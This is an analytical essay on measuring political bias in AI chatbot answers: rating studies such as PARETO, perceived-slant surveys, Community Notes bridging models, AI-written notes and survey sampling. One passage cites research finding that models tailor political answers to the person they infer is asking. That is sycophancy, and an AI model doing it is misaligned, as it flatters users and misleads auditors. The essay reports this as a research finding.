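The 1,600 answers received 29,736 evaluations, an average of only about 19 each, or roughly nine from each side. Each of the 160 combinations of an issue and a type of answer received about 186 evaluations, or 93 from each side if the sides were equally large. Each type of answer received about 3,717 evaluations across all issues.

The likely sampling error depends on how much individual ratings vary. If their standard deviation is 0.3, which is plausible for this scale, the typical errors are as follows.

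| Figure | Ratings per side | Error in one side's approval | Error in the gap between sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 9 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| One type of answer on one issue | 93 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| One type of answer on all issues | 1,859 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

GPT's average lean of 0.12 is far too large to be chance, while the leans of 0.01 for Grok and the balanced answers can't be distinguished from zero. The balanced answers' typical gap of 0.03 on single issues is about what chance would produce if both sides liked them equally. The true errors are somewhat larger than the table shows, because there were only ten examples of each type of answer per issue and each participant rated four answers.

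The number of issues on the frontier is less certain, since it depends on many small differences. The gap between GPT's 15 issues and Grok's one is hard to explain by chance, but the gap between GPT's 15 and Claude's 13 could easily be chance. The data also can't reliably identify the best answer to a single prompt. Stray and colleagues define maximum equal approval for single prompts, but they compared types of answers averaged over ten prompts. Measuring individual answers as precisely would take about ten times as many evaluations.

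### Charged questions and the word "fair"

Answers to charged prompts received significantly lower approval than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was clearest for the models' default responses. Survey questions and political quizzes would not reveal this weakness, because their authors try to word them neutrally.

Approval might be lower because the models write worse answers to loaded questions, or because participants were reacting to the questions themselves. Participants saw the prompts but hadn't written them, so someone who disliked a hostile question may have given a reasonable reply a low rating. People who ask such questions in real life might rate the answers quite differently.

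Charged questions can also change which side a model takes. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models adapt to the person who seems to be asking. PARETO has equal numbers of prompts charged in each direction, so a model that always agreed with the asker would show no average lean on any issue. It could still score badly, because each side would see it endorse the other side's loaded questions. Agreement with the asker can't fully explain Grok's results, since Grok did lean on individual issues.

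Ratings also depend on the statement people are asked to rate. When Stray and colleagues used "This AI response is fair" instead of "I approve of this AI response", the drop in ratings from a one-sided answer to a balanced one shrank from about 8 percent to 2 percent or less. People seem to somewhat prefer answers that agree with them, but to consider balanced answers about as fair. A developer who wants to show that balanced answers don't lower ratings could therefore ask about fairness, while one who worries about losing users should probably ask about approval.

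Across all the answers, people agreed most that an answer was fair or summarized the issue well, and least that they could trust the AI or would use it again. Ratings of the seven statements were correlated, which Stray and colleagues interpret as evidence of a single underlying attitude. The weakest correlations were for "This AI response is biased against my view", the only statement where agreement meant a worse rating. People rated the statements one after another for the same answer, which may have made their ratings more alike than in separate surveys.

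### The perceived-slant study

A year earlier, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had measured whether people saw a political slant in models' answers. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Participants saw the answers in pairs. Grimmer told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the team asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then asked the direction of the bias.

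If the answers appeared equally often, each model's answer on each topic was in up to 500 of these comparisons. That is more than PARETO's 186 ratings per issue and answer type, but the comparisons cover fewer distinct prompts.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, where negative numbers mean a perceived slant toward Democrats, and people saw that slant on 27 topics. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and people saw its answers as slanted toward Democrats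 on six topics, toward Republicans on three and toward neither on 21.

Asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters considered this answer left-leaning. When Westwood's team instructed a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states disagree.

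Such instructions generally reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "sides". People trusted these answers more and were more willing to use the model. Similarly, in PARETO, conservatives rated GPT's balanced answers 0.08 higher than its default answers, while liberals rated them only 0.03 lower. Both studies suggest that a developer could win over many conservatives while losing little approval from liberals.

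The studies conflict on whether people prefer balanced answers to answers they agree with. In *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay about a later run of the slant study, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to unslanted answers than to answers slanted toward either party. In PARETO, both sides preferred answers that agreed with them. Part of the explanation may be that "quality" is closer in meaning to "fair" than to "I approve". When PARETO's participants rated fairness, they rated balanced answers almost as high as answers on their own side. Hall also sorts answers by the slant people saw in them, and people may see less slant in an answer because they think it is good. PARETO avoids this problem because its researchers decided in advance which answers were one-sided and assigned them at random.

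Slant and approval are also different properties. A refusal can have no slant and still get little approval. An answer could seem to favor one party and still get equal approval from both sides of an issue, because many people disagree with their party on some issues.

### Why Grok's position differs

xAI's models had the second-strongest left slant in the original study, and Hall writes that Grok came out as the most left-slanted model in the later run, which covered models released by late summer 2025. In PARETO, published in 2026, the two sides approved of Grok almost equally.

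Grok may have changed. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that they had changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the one clear exception. But the studies also used different questions, prompts and measures.

Three other tests from 2026 help to separate these explanations. For the Washington Post, Schaul gave newer models questions from Westwood's study and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased*, 2026). A Swedish team classified about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 Swedish issues (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). The research studio Convovo made two models name the candidate to vote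 for in nearly 500 US midterm races, according to a TechCrunch story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

| Test | Version of Grok | Task | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant study, 2025 | Several xAI models | Policy questions; people judge the slant | Second most left-slanted company |
| Stray and colleagues, 2026 | 4.1 | Reddit questions; people rate approval | Equal but fairly low approval |
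| Schaul, June 2026 | 4.3 | Policy questions in 30 words | Only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of answers |
| Chalmers University of Technology, October 2026 | Not stated | 77 kinds of writing task | Unlike the other models on migration, crime and gender |
| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | 4.7 | Must name one candidate | Republican in 92 percent of answers |

Grok 4.3 is newer than the version in PARETO, but on Westwood's questions it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. It also gave more right-leaning answers than any other model Schaul tested. The version change may therefore be part of the explanation, but the questions and prompts probably matter at least as much.

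Some of Westwood's questions make a left-leaning result likely for almost any model. One asks whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. As *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out, most Republicans would also say no, so a "no" is weak evidence of a left-wing slant. PARETO's questions come closer to real divisions within the public and include deportation and transgender athletes, two issues on which Grok leaned conservative. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok 4.3 likewise gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Musk's views. The Swedish team also found Grok unusual on migration and gender.

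The instructions also have a large effect. Schaul told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and not to give "the essay" a title. With these instructions, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* repeated the test and found that the share was 62 percent without the word limit and 34 percent without any of the instructions. Leaving out questions on which few people in either party hold the position assigned to their party reduced the share to 15.8 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 38 percent with all the instructions to zero.

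The author suspects that the word "essay" encourages models to argue for one side, but the differences were too small to be sure. Westwood's team had used the same instructions with a longer word limit, while PARETO's prompt asked only for a 150-word response. The essay wording might have made Grok more one-sided in the slant study, but the repeat test didn't include Grok.

The format can make a large difference for GPT too. In Convovo's test, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers when it had to name one candidate, but the Swedish team found that GPT's writing was mostly neutral and balanced. OpenAI objected that Convovo had used the developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. None of these studies tested the same version of Grok with both kinds of rating, which would be the most direct way to settle the question.

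### False balance and truth

Critics of neutrality often point to cases where one side is plainly right. Hall recalls that in 2024, when asked whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. In Schaul's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest. Rewarding answers for pleasing everybody could make such failures more common.

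Few of PARETO's raters complained of false balance. Stray and colleagues had a language model sort the comments of people who gave an answer an average rating of 0.25 or lower. Only 4 percent of the 3,717 evaluations of balanced answers, or roughly 150, were that low, and about 10 percent of their comments, or about 15, complained of false balance. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". However, Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values and divide the public, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of how people would react to a balanced answer about vaccines.

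They defend balance on harder questions partly on political grounds. They argue that leaving out a dangerous idea won't make it go away if many people hold it, and that a faction that feels excluded from democratic debate may turn against democracy. They would still exclude some material, such as incitement to imminent violence. Stray adds that equal treatment rests on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views and doesn't imply that the views are equally good.

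A related objection is that people may approve of inaccurate answers. Stray and colleagues expect each side to catch the other's misleading claims. They also argue that facts and values are hard to separate in practice, because people's values affect which sources they trust, and they cite research by Martel and colleagues finding that political motives helped rather than hindered crowdsourced fact-checking. But fact-checkers set out to find errors, while PARETO's participants read a short text and said whether they approved of it. The study didn't measure the answers' accuracy, so it can't show that accurate answers get more approval.

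Hall would have a model say so when the evidence is overwhelming, and explain the trade-offs when values conflict or the evidence is mixed. This seems right, but someone has to decide which questions are settled, and people disagree about that too.

### Unequal sides

Another criticism, which Stray and colleagues trace to the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, is that formal equality under oppression reproduces the status quo. They first reply that equal approval protects minorities, but this reply works only when the smaller side also has less power. If a rich minority opposes a tax that most people want, equal approval gives extra weight to people who already have more power.

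Stray and colleagues also reply that an AI that openly favored the weaker side would probably lose the other side's trust, defeating the purpose of a shared source of information. They add that the sides often disagree about which of them is weaker, so a developer who wanted to correct for power would first have to settle that dispute. These are good reasons to make equal approval the default, but they don't show that it is fair in every conflict. Stray and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight.

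### The hostile media effect

People with strong opinions may see even a balanced answer as biased. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, and many studies of news coverage have found it. The comments in PARETO show something similar. Among people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45 percent complained that it was one-sided, close to the 49 percent among people who disliked a default response.

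If both groups are equally suspicious of AI, the effect lowers all the scores but needn't change which answer scores best, whereas it can if one group is more suspicious. Suppose that group 2 rates every answer 0.10 lower because it distrusts AI. An even-handed answer that would otherwise get 0.70 from both groups gets 0.70 from group 1 and 0.60 from group 2. An answer tilted toward group 2 that would otherwise get 0.66 and 0.74 gets 0.66 and 0.64. Both maximum equal approval and minimum approval would choose the tilted answer, so group 2 would benefit from its distrust.

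Researchers could subtract each group's average rating first, much as the Community Notes software subtracts rater leniency. But a group may give low ratings because the answers are slanted against it, and subtracting its average would hide that slant. In PARETO, both sides rated the balanced answers almost the same, which suggests that any difference in suspicion was small among those participants.

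Suspicion can also change. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which both Democrats and Republicans saw more bias in ChatGPT after researchers told them it was biased against their party. The researchers worried that coverage of "woke AI" in right-wing media had influenced some conservatives before the experiment. A media campaign could therefore lower one side's approval without any change in the answers. Hiding the model's name, as both rating studies did, protects against this only partly, because people still know they are reading an AI's answer.

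It is unclear to what extent better writing can overcome such suspicion. In *Can AI Debias the News* (2026), using AI to replace loaded words in left-leaning news articles had no significant effect on how biased or trustworthy conservatives found them. The researchers suspect that readers respond more to how an argument is framed than to individual words. Both rating studies are consistent with that explanation, since their balanced or neutral answers added the other side's arguments instead of only softening the language.

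### Neutrality as a matter of degree

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that AI cannot be politically neutral because people disagree about what is neutral, and because training data, algorithms and interactions with users all introduce bias. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, adds that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, since even a moderate view is a political position. Fisher and colleagues still want developers to approximate neutrality, and propose eight techniques for doing so in a model's answers, in the system around it and across the range of AI systems available.

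Stray thinks a neutral AI may change people's political views, because people should be able to change their minds after hearing the best case for each side. A model trained never to change anyone's views would have to withhold good arguments and relevant facts whenever they might persuade someone. Stray still takes the worry about political influence seriously, and cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with several models moved people's voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points.

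Equal approval doesn't require finding a neutral point, because it depends on how people on each side react to an answer, not on where the answer lies between left and right. Stray and colleagues don't claim their balanced answers are free of all bias, and they expect other answers could score higher. In Fisher and colleagues' terms, equal approval is best understood as one approximation among several. Its result can change with the choice of sides, the raters and the statement they rate, as the difference between "fair" and "I approve" shows.

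## Defining the opposed groups: stated positions, political labels and rating patterns

An answer that both Democrats and Republicans approve of may still divide people in other ways, such as by how much they trust public health agencies. A cross-group approval score measures only divisions between the groups it compares, so researchers have to decide which groups to treat as opposed. They have four main ways to do this.

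| Way of defining groups | Data it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Party or ideology label | One question per rater, or a label that a recruitment firm already holds | Hides disagreement within each party |
| Stated position on the issue | One question per issue | Forces varied views into a few options |
| Clusters of people who vote alike | Each rater's votes on many statements about the issue | May cut up a smooth range of opinion, or leave tiny groups |
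| Latent factor | Many ratings per rater, with plenty of overlap between raters | Doesn't say what the line of disagreement means, and misses other lines |

### Party labels and positions on the issue

A party label is the cheapest option, since one question covers every topic. Its weakness is that many people disagree with their party. Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans oppose the death penalty (invented figures). Opponents of the death penalty rate an answer 0.80 and supporters rate it 0.40, whatever their party. The average rating is then 0.68 among Democrats and 0.52 among Republicans, so a gap of 0.40 between the two positions shrinks to 0.16 between the parties. When approval depends only on people's position:

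gap between parties = gap between positions × difference in the share of each party holding the position

If both parties were split the same way on the death penalty, the gap between them would be zero no matter how one-sided the answer was.

Stray and colleagues avoided this problem in PARETO by sorting people separately on each issue. They searched hundreds of survey questions for ones that captured the main disagreement. On abortion, for example, one side thought it should be legal in all or most cases, and the other that it should be illegal in all or most cases. The researchers used political labels to recruit a balanced sample, but not to decide which side of an issue a participant was on.

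To see whether this made a difference, they ran a principal-component analysis of the participants' positions, which finds the combination of issues along which people differ most, then the combination that explains the largest share of the remaining differences, and so on. If American opinion were one-dimensional, every issue would line up with the first combination.

The first combination ran from liberal to conservative, but many issues pointed in clearly different directions. Labor unions and the death penalty were nearly at right angles to it, so how liberal people were overall was a poor predictor of their views on these two issues. Individuals also did not consistently take the liberal or the conservative side on all four issues they saw. Because each participant answered only four of the 20 questions, an average of about 235 people answered any given pair. That is enough to show that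 some issues fit the first combination badly, but not to rank the issues precisely by fit.

Sorting people by stated position has weaknesses too. The groups depend on which question the researchers ask, so someone who wants background checks but opposes a ban on rifles could land on either side of the gun debate. Asking people to take a side just before they rate an answer might also make their ratings more partisan.

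### Clusters of people who vote alike

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines groups by how people voted. The 1,208 American participants each received three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view and voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by others. Software adapted from Polis then grouped people who had voted alike, choosing the number of groups with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other one.

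On gun control, this produced six viewpoints, compared with PARETO's two sides. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. Another 5 percent or so accepted the need for regulation but also affirmed the right to own guns. A two-sided question would have put each person in this smaller group in one camp or the other, and that camp's average would have hidden their reactions to an answer.

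Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that such groups reflect how people understand one another's views. Using a language model to sort the statements could introduce the model's biases. Their checks found that the groups differed in viewpoint. But about 60 people answered each question, so if 5 percent of them share a viewpoint, that group has only about three people, and one careless voter could change its verdict on an answer. The silhouette score can also be calculated only for two or more groups, so the method divides people even when their opinions vary gradually.

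### Checking the Community Notes factor against outside measures

A latent factor model does not require deciding how many groups there are. Wojcik and colleagues contrast their model with Polis on this point, since theirs places raters along a continuous line instead of sorting them into clusters. However, it needs a lot of data. It counts only raters with at least ten ratings, and PARETO's participants rated four answers each, so the model could not have placed them reliably.

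The software also doesn't identify what its line of disagreement is about. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, investigated this in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil and Poland. They refitted the one-factor model to the public data, which by March 2025 held 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They measured political positions independently, using the members of parliament that each X account followed. Accounts that followed similar politicians got similar positions. The researchers then used an expert survey of political parties to convert those positions into a left-right scale and a scale of hostility to elites.

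They then tested whether a post author's position on their country's main political dimension predicted which side of the Community Notes line the post's notes fell on. When one note is picked at random from each side, the post authors' positions put the two in the right order about 81 percent of the time, on average across the 13 countries, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure ranged from 73 percent in Israel to 85 percent in Poland. In the United States, 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side, and almost as large a share of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

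The line resembles each country's main political divide, although the software received no information about politics. In Japan and Brazil, it also partly reflects attitudes to elites. The main test is indirect because it locates the people who wrote posts, not the raters. X releases ratings under pseudonyms, so researchers can't look up what the raters believe.

Notes on divisive subjects are less likely to score well when the line captures the main divide. During the 2024 presidential election in the United States, X published 6.9 percent of election-related notes, compared with 14.7 percent of all notes from the same weeks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found smaller differences around elections in Britain, France and Germany. X published 39 percent of notes about scams and impersonation. They conclude that the system leaves polarizing content under-moderated by design. They did not measure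 whether the unpublished election notes were accurate, so some of the difference may come from notes that argued about opinions. Scores for AI answers should be compared only between answers to the same question, since a low score may reflect how divisive the subject is.

### A second line of disagreement

If the line mixes left-right politics with attitudes to elites, one number per rater may not be enough. *Two Fault Lines* refits the Community Notes model with two factors, so each rater and each note has a position on two lines instead of one. The refit uses 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million raters gave to 2.33 million notes, from data released in June 2026.

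Adding factors to a model nearly always improves its fit to the training data, even if the extra factors capture only noise. The researchers therefore hid 2 percent of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones.

| Factors per rater and note | Typical error on hidden ratings (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
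| Three | 0.289 |

A second factor reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first had, and a third made almost no difference. These figures come from a smaller July 2026 release, with 55.7 million ratings, because X had replaced the June data. The researchers had already compared one and two factors on the June data, where the error was 0.294 with one factor and 0.278 with two.

They also shuffled the ratings at random and fitted the model again. The factors no longer improved the predictions, but the second factor still accounted for about half of the variation in the notes' positions. Evidence that an axis is real therefore comes from better predictions rather than from a large share of the variation.

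To test whether the second factor merely reflected what each note was about, the researchers estimated raters' positions from eight topics, leaving out COVID and Ukraine, and then predicted how the same people rated notes on those two. Adding the second factor cut the prediction error from 0.335 to 0.271 for COVID and from 0.352 to 0.282 for Ukraine. When they shuffled the raters' second positions, the improvement disappeared. Raters evidently have a second viewpoint that carries over from one subject to another.

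The content of that viewpoint is less certain. The researchers read the first axis as left-right politics, because notes on immigration and elections were among the most spread out along it. They read the second as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lay furthest from its center. But nobody asked the raters how much they trusted institutions, and the researchers describe the label as their own interpretation. The second dimension in the COVID and Ukraine test was weakly correlated with both the trust axis and the political axis, to about the same degree. Part of the trust axis may also reflect region or language.

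Active raters form two separate camps on the political axis but are spread along a gradient on the trust axis, so dividing people into "trusting" and "distrusting" groups requires an arbitrary cutoff.

The researchers then took notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, and sorted them into fifths by distance from the center of the trust axis. X had published 71.5 percent of the notes in the fifth nearest the center and 11.7 percent of those in the fifth furthest from it.

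The researchers caution against concluding that X's one-factor model wrongly blocks notes that bridge the political divide, because some of the notes may just be less helpful. Their intercepts were low whether the model had one factor or two, so under X's present rule a two-factor model wouldn't publish them either. It is hard to tell whether such notes are less helpful or wrongly blocked, because a rating can't go above 1. If half of the raters give a note 0.60 less than the other half do, its average can't exceed 0.70. Any note that deeply divides people is therefore likely to have a low intercept, whatever they are divided about.

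The second factor does show that people at one end of the trust axis like these notes. A designer could use it to require agreement across both axes, which would be stricter than the present rule, or to accept agreement across either, which would be more lenient. *Two Fault Lines* leaves that choice open.

### One answer, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice of grouping can matter. Someone asks a chatbot whether schools should require a new vaccine. Answer A relies on figures from public health agencies. Answer B weighs parents' rights against children's safety without relying on any agency, but its wording appeals slightly more to Democrats. Four equally large groups rate both answers.

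| Raters | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who trust health agencies | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Democrats who distrust them | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Republicans who trust health agencies | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Republicans who distrust them | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Grouped by party, A scores 0.65 with both sides, while B scores 0.66 with Democrats and 0.54 with Republicans. A looks perfectly balanced, and it wins under both minimum approval and maximum equal approval. Grouped by trust, A scores 0.90 and 0.40, while B scores 0.60 with both sides, so B wins under both rules. The equal-weight mean is 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B under either grouping, so A wins both times, but the mean doesn't show that half of each party dislikes A.

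Grouping by party hides the split here because trust is equally common in both parties. If 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans trusted the agencies, A would score 0.80 with Democrats and 0.50 with Republicans, and minimum approval would choose B under the party grouping too. *Two Fault Lines* found that the political and trust axes are largely independent, so researchers shouldn't rely on party as a proxy for trust.

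For this question, the best single grouping is probably people's position on the vaccine requirement, since party and trust are both likely to influence that position. This supports using PARETO's approach by default. Researchers could also ask a question or two about trust and check whether an answer that looks balanced on the issue still divides people by how much they trust.

### Raters who adapt to the score

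Groups inferred from ratings can change when raters adjust to the scoring system. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and new contributors had to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditing the Auditors* that this put pressure on people with minority views. After the change, the share of raters on the less populated side of the line fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and those who remained were closer to the center. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note suited a rater's viewpoint and how the rater scored it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Posts on controversial topics also received fewer notes than other posts.

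Bertani and colleagues found a similar shift but interpret it more favorably. In their data, raters began to divide less sharply into two camps in March 2022, just after the bridging model replaced simple voting and six months before the new reward. They suggest the model encouraged contributors to judge notes across their usual political boundaries.

The timing means the September reward can't be the whole explanation. The ratings don't show whether contributors have become more fair-minded or learned to hide disagreement, because both would produce the same record. Either way, an answer could appear to bridge a divide because the measured divide has shrunk. This is less of a concern in a one-off survey such as PARETO, where participants gain nothing by agreeing with the majority. It would matter if a company continuously collected ratings of its chatbot and rewarded raters for consensus.

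Manipulation is another risk. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated realistic raters and found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes.

### AI-written notes

Community Notes already applies a latent-factor score to notes that language models write. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and models write notes but only people rate them, and X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Notes are short factual corrections, so they are an easier case than answers about abortion or gun control.

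Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer on X for three months, using a Grok model to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to write. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X published 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Because X's scoring model pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, the comparison of publication rates was unfair to the AI.

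To correct for this, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the intercepts. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. A slightly larger share of the AI notes would also have been published, but that difference could be due to chance.

Li and Bakker also divided raters by latent factor into left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning groups. Summing the coefficients of their statistical model gives these average helpfulness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

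| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

They describe the AI notes as better rated across the political spectrum. These averages support that, but the improvement among right-leaning raters is close to zero. The average of the left and right groups rises from 0.74 to 0.79, while minimum approval rises by only 0.01 and the gap between left and right grows from 0.03 to 0.11. Whether the AI notes were much better at bridging therefore depends on which formula is used. In a version of the model that used each rater's exact position, the AI notes' advantage disappeared at about 0.55 on the right and at about 1.0 on the left.

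Raters' comments suggest some reasons for the AI notes' scores. Critical raters were less likely to call an AI note argumentative or biased than a human one (15 percent compared with 22 percent). They were more likely to say an AI note wasn't needed (37 percent compared with 26 percent), often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

X's own AI writer has since become the largest source of published notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 the AI writer wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones, while using 22 percent of all ratings. Of the posts with a published note, 42 percent had no human-written note.

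These results reflect selection as well as good writing. The system concentrates on posts that it predicts are likely to end up with a published note. It trains one of its two writing models on what raters found helpful in the past, and filters the drafts before submitting them. Once a note has at least three ratings, another model estimates its chances of success, using separate counts of ratings from people on the negative side, in the middle and on the positive side of the latent factor. The system then deletes notes that are likely to fail. A high success rate achieved this way doesn't show that the AI could write a broadly acceptable note on any given post.

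X is also trying a more direct use of feedback. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes notes that a model drafts and then updates as people rate them and suggest changes. The usual scoring model decides the notes' status.

When developers use a latent-factor score to train a model or select its text, the model may miss the same disagreements that the score misses. X's deletion model places raters on a single line, so it cannot directly distinguish a note that divides people by trust in institutions from one that everybody finds mediocre. Few developers are making these choices. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in a study that ran to March 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, warned that the topics and languages of the notes reflect how operators set up the accounts. Human raters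 still decide which notes appear, but they can choose only from those that people or models have proposed.

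## Who the respondents and raters are

Opinion-matching scores and cross-group approval scores rely on different people. For opinion matching, researchers reuse surveys in which pollsters questioned a sample of the public. To measure approval, they need people to read and rate new text, and mostly hire them through websites where anyone can sign up for paid studies. Both kinds of sample differ from the public in ways that can change the scores.

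### Random samples and volunteers

The answers in OpinionQA come from a probability-based panel. To build one, pollsters draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, and invite the people they reach to take surveys regularly. An opt-in sample instead consists of people who answered an advertisement, joined a website that offers rewards or enrolled themselves in a panel. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) explains that even pollsters with a random sample know only the chance of selecting each address or number, not how likely each person is to join the panel or keep taking surveys.

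Pollsters use weights to correct for some of this non-response. Suppose people without a degree make up 60 percent of adults but only 40 percent of respondents. Each respondent without a degree then counts as 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 people, and each graduate as 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67.

Pew Research Center (2023) tested the accuracy of weighted samples by giving the same questionnaire to six samples, totaling 29,937 US adults, in the summer of 2021. Three samples were probability-based and three were opt-in. Pew compared the weighted results with government data on 28 subjects, such as employment, health and voting. The probability-based samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For example, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points and understated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. *The Accuracy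 of Measurements*, which used a different set of 50 measures, also found that opt-in panels were the least accurate, even after weighting by demographics.

All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who agree to take surveys are also more likely to vote. OpinionQA's reference population is therefore likely to be somewhat more politically engaged than the public.

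On a question with two options, a survey error of 2.6 points changes OpinionQA's score by at most 0.026. That is small compared with how far most models fell short of a perfect match in 2023. It matters more when compared with the 0.06 difference between text-davinci-003's scores with liberals and with very conservative people, although errors on different questions partly cancel out. Pew's comparison covered only facts. There is no official record of people's opinions, so the errors in opinion questions could be larger or smaller.

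### Small groups and uneven country coverage

A poll that describes the whole public precisely may include few members of a small group. If a group makes up 2 percent of a poll of 5,000 people, it has 100 respondents. On a two-option question that divides the group evenly, the typical sampling error is 5 points. A model that matched the group's true opinion exactly would score about 0.96 on average, compared with 0.99 if all 5,000 respondents belonged to the group. Sampling error lowers the average score only for close matches. When a model is 30 points off, sampling error raises its score about as often as it lowers it.

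Weights make small groups less precise still, because a few people may count for a lot. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted respondents who would provide the same precision:

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

If half of the 100 respondents have a weight of 1 and the other half have a weight of 3, the effective number is 200² ÷ 500 = 80. More respondents would help, but the Pew Research Center notes that reaching enough members of small groups can be particularly costly in a probability panel. Dividing groups further makes this harder because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, an estimate by age, gender and religion may be based on far fewer people than one by gender alone.

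Another problem with GlobalOpinionQA is that its surveys did not ask every question in every country. Durmus and colleagues calculate a country's opinion distribution only for the questions its people answered. They count each respondent equally, whereas Santurkar and colleagues used survey weights. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that they inherit any faults in the surveys.

Uneven coverage can make a model look closer to one country than another when it isn't. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on non-religious questions and 0.90 on religious ones in every country, much like two of the models in Shankar's study. It will then score 0.94 for a country where 20 percent of the survey questions are religious, and 0.92 for one where 60 percent are. Researchers can avoid this by comparing countries only on questions that all of them were asked, though this leaves fewer questions.

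### How PARETO recruited its participants

All of PARETO's participants came from Prolific, a company whose members take online studies for pay. Pilot studies had attracted too many liberals, so Stray and colleagues set quotas of 45 percent conservatives, 15 percent moderates and 40 percent liberals, using the political labels members had earlier reported to Prolific.

The researchers first paid $2.25 for a task they expected to take ten minutes. Within a few days they had enough liberals and moderates but not enough conservatives, so they reopened the study to conservatives only and paid $3.00. The final sample was mostly female, with an average age of 40, and about three-quarters were 49 or younger. Its racial makeup was close to that of the United States.

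The quotas gave the researchers enough conservatives to measure their approval precisely, but did not determine which conservatives took part. Those who join an online panel may be younger than other conservatives, more comfortable with technology or more willing to help university researchers. A sample can be politically balanced and still be unusual in other ways. Pew's opt-in samples, for instance, were accurate about how people had voted in 2020 but far off on food stamps and employment.

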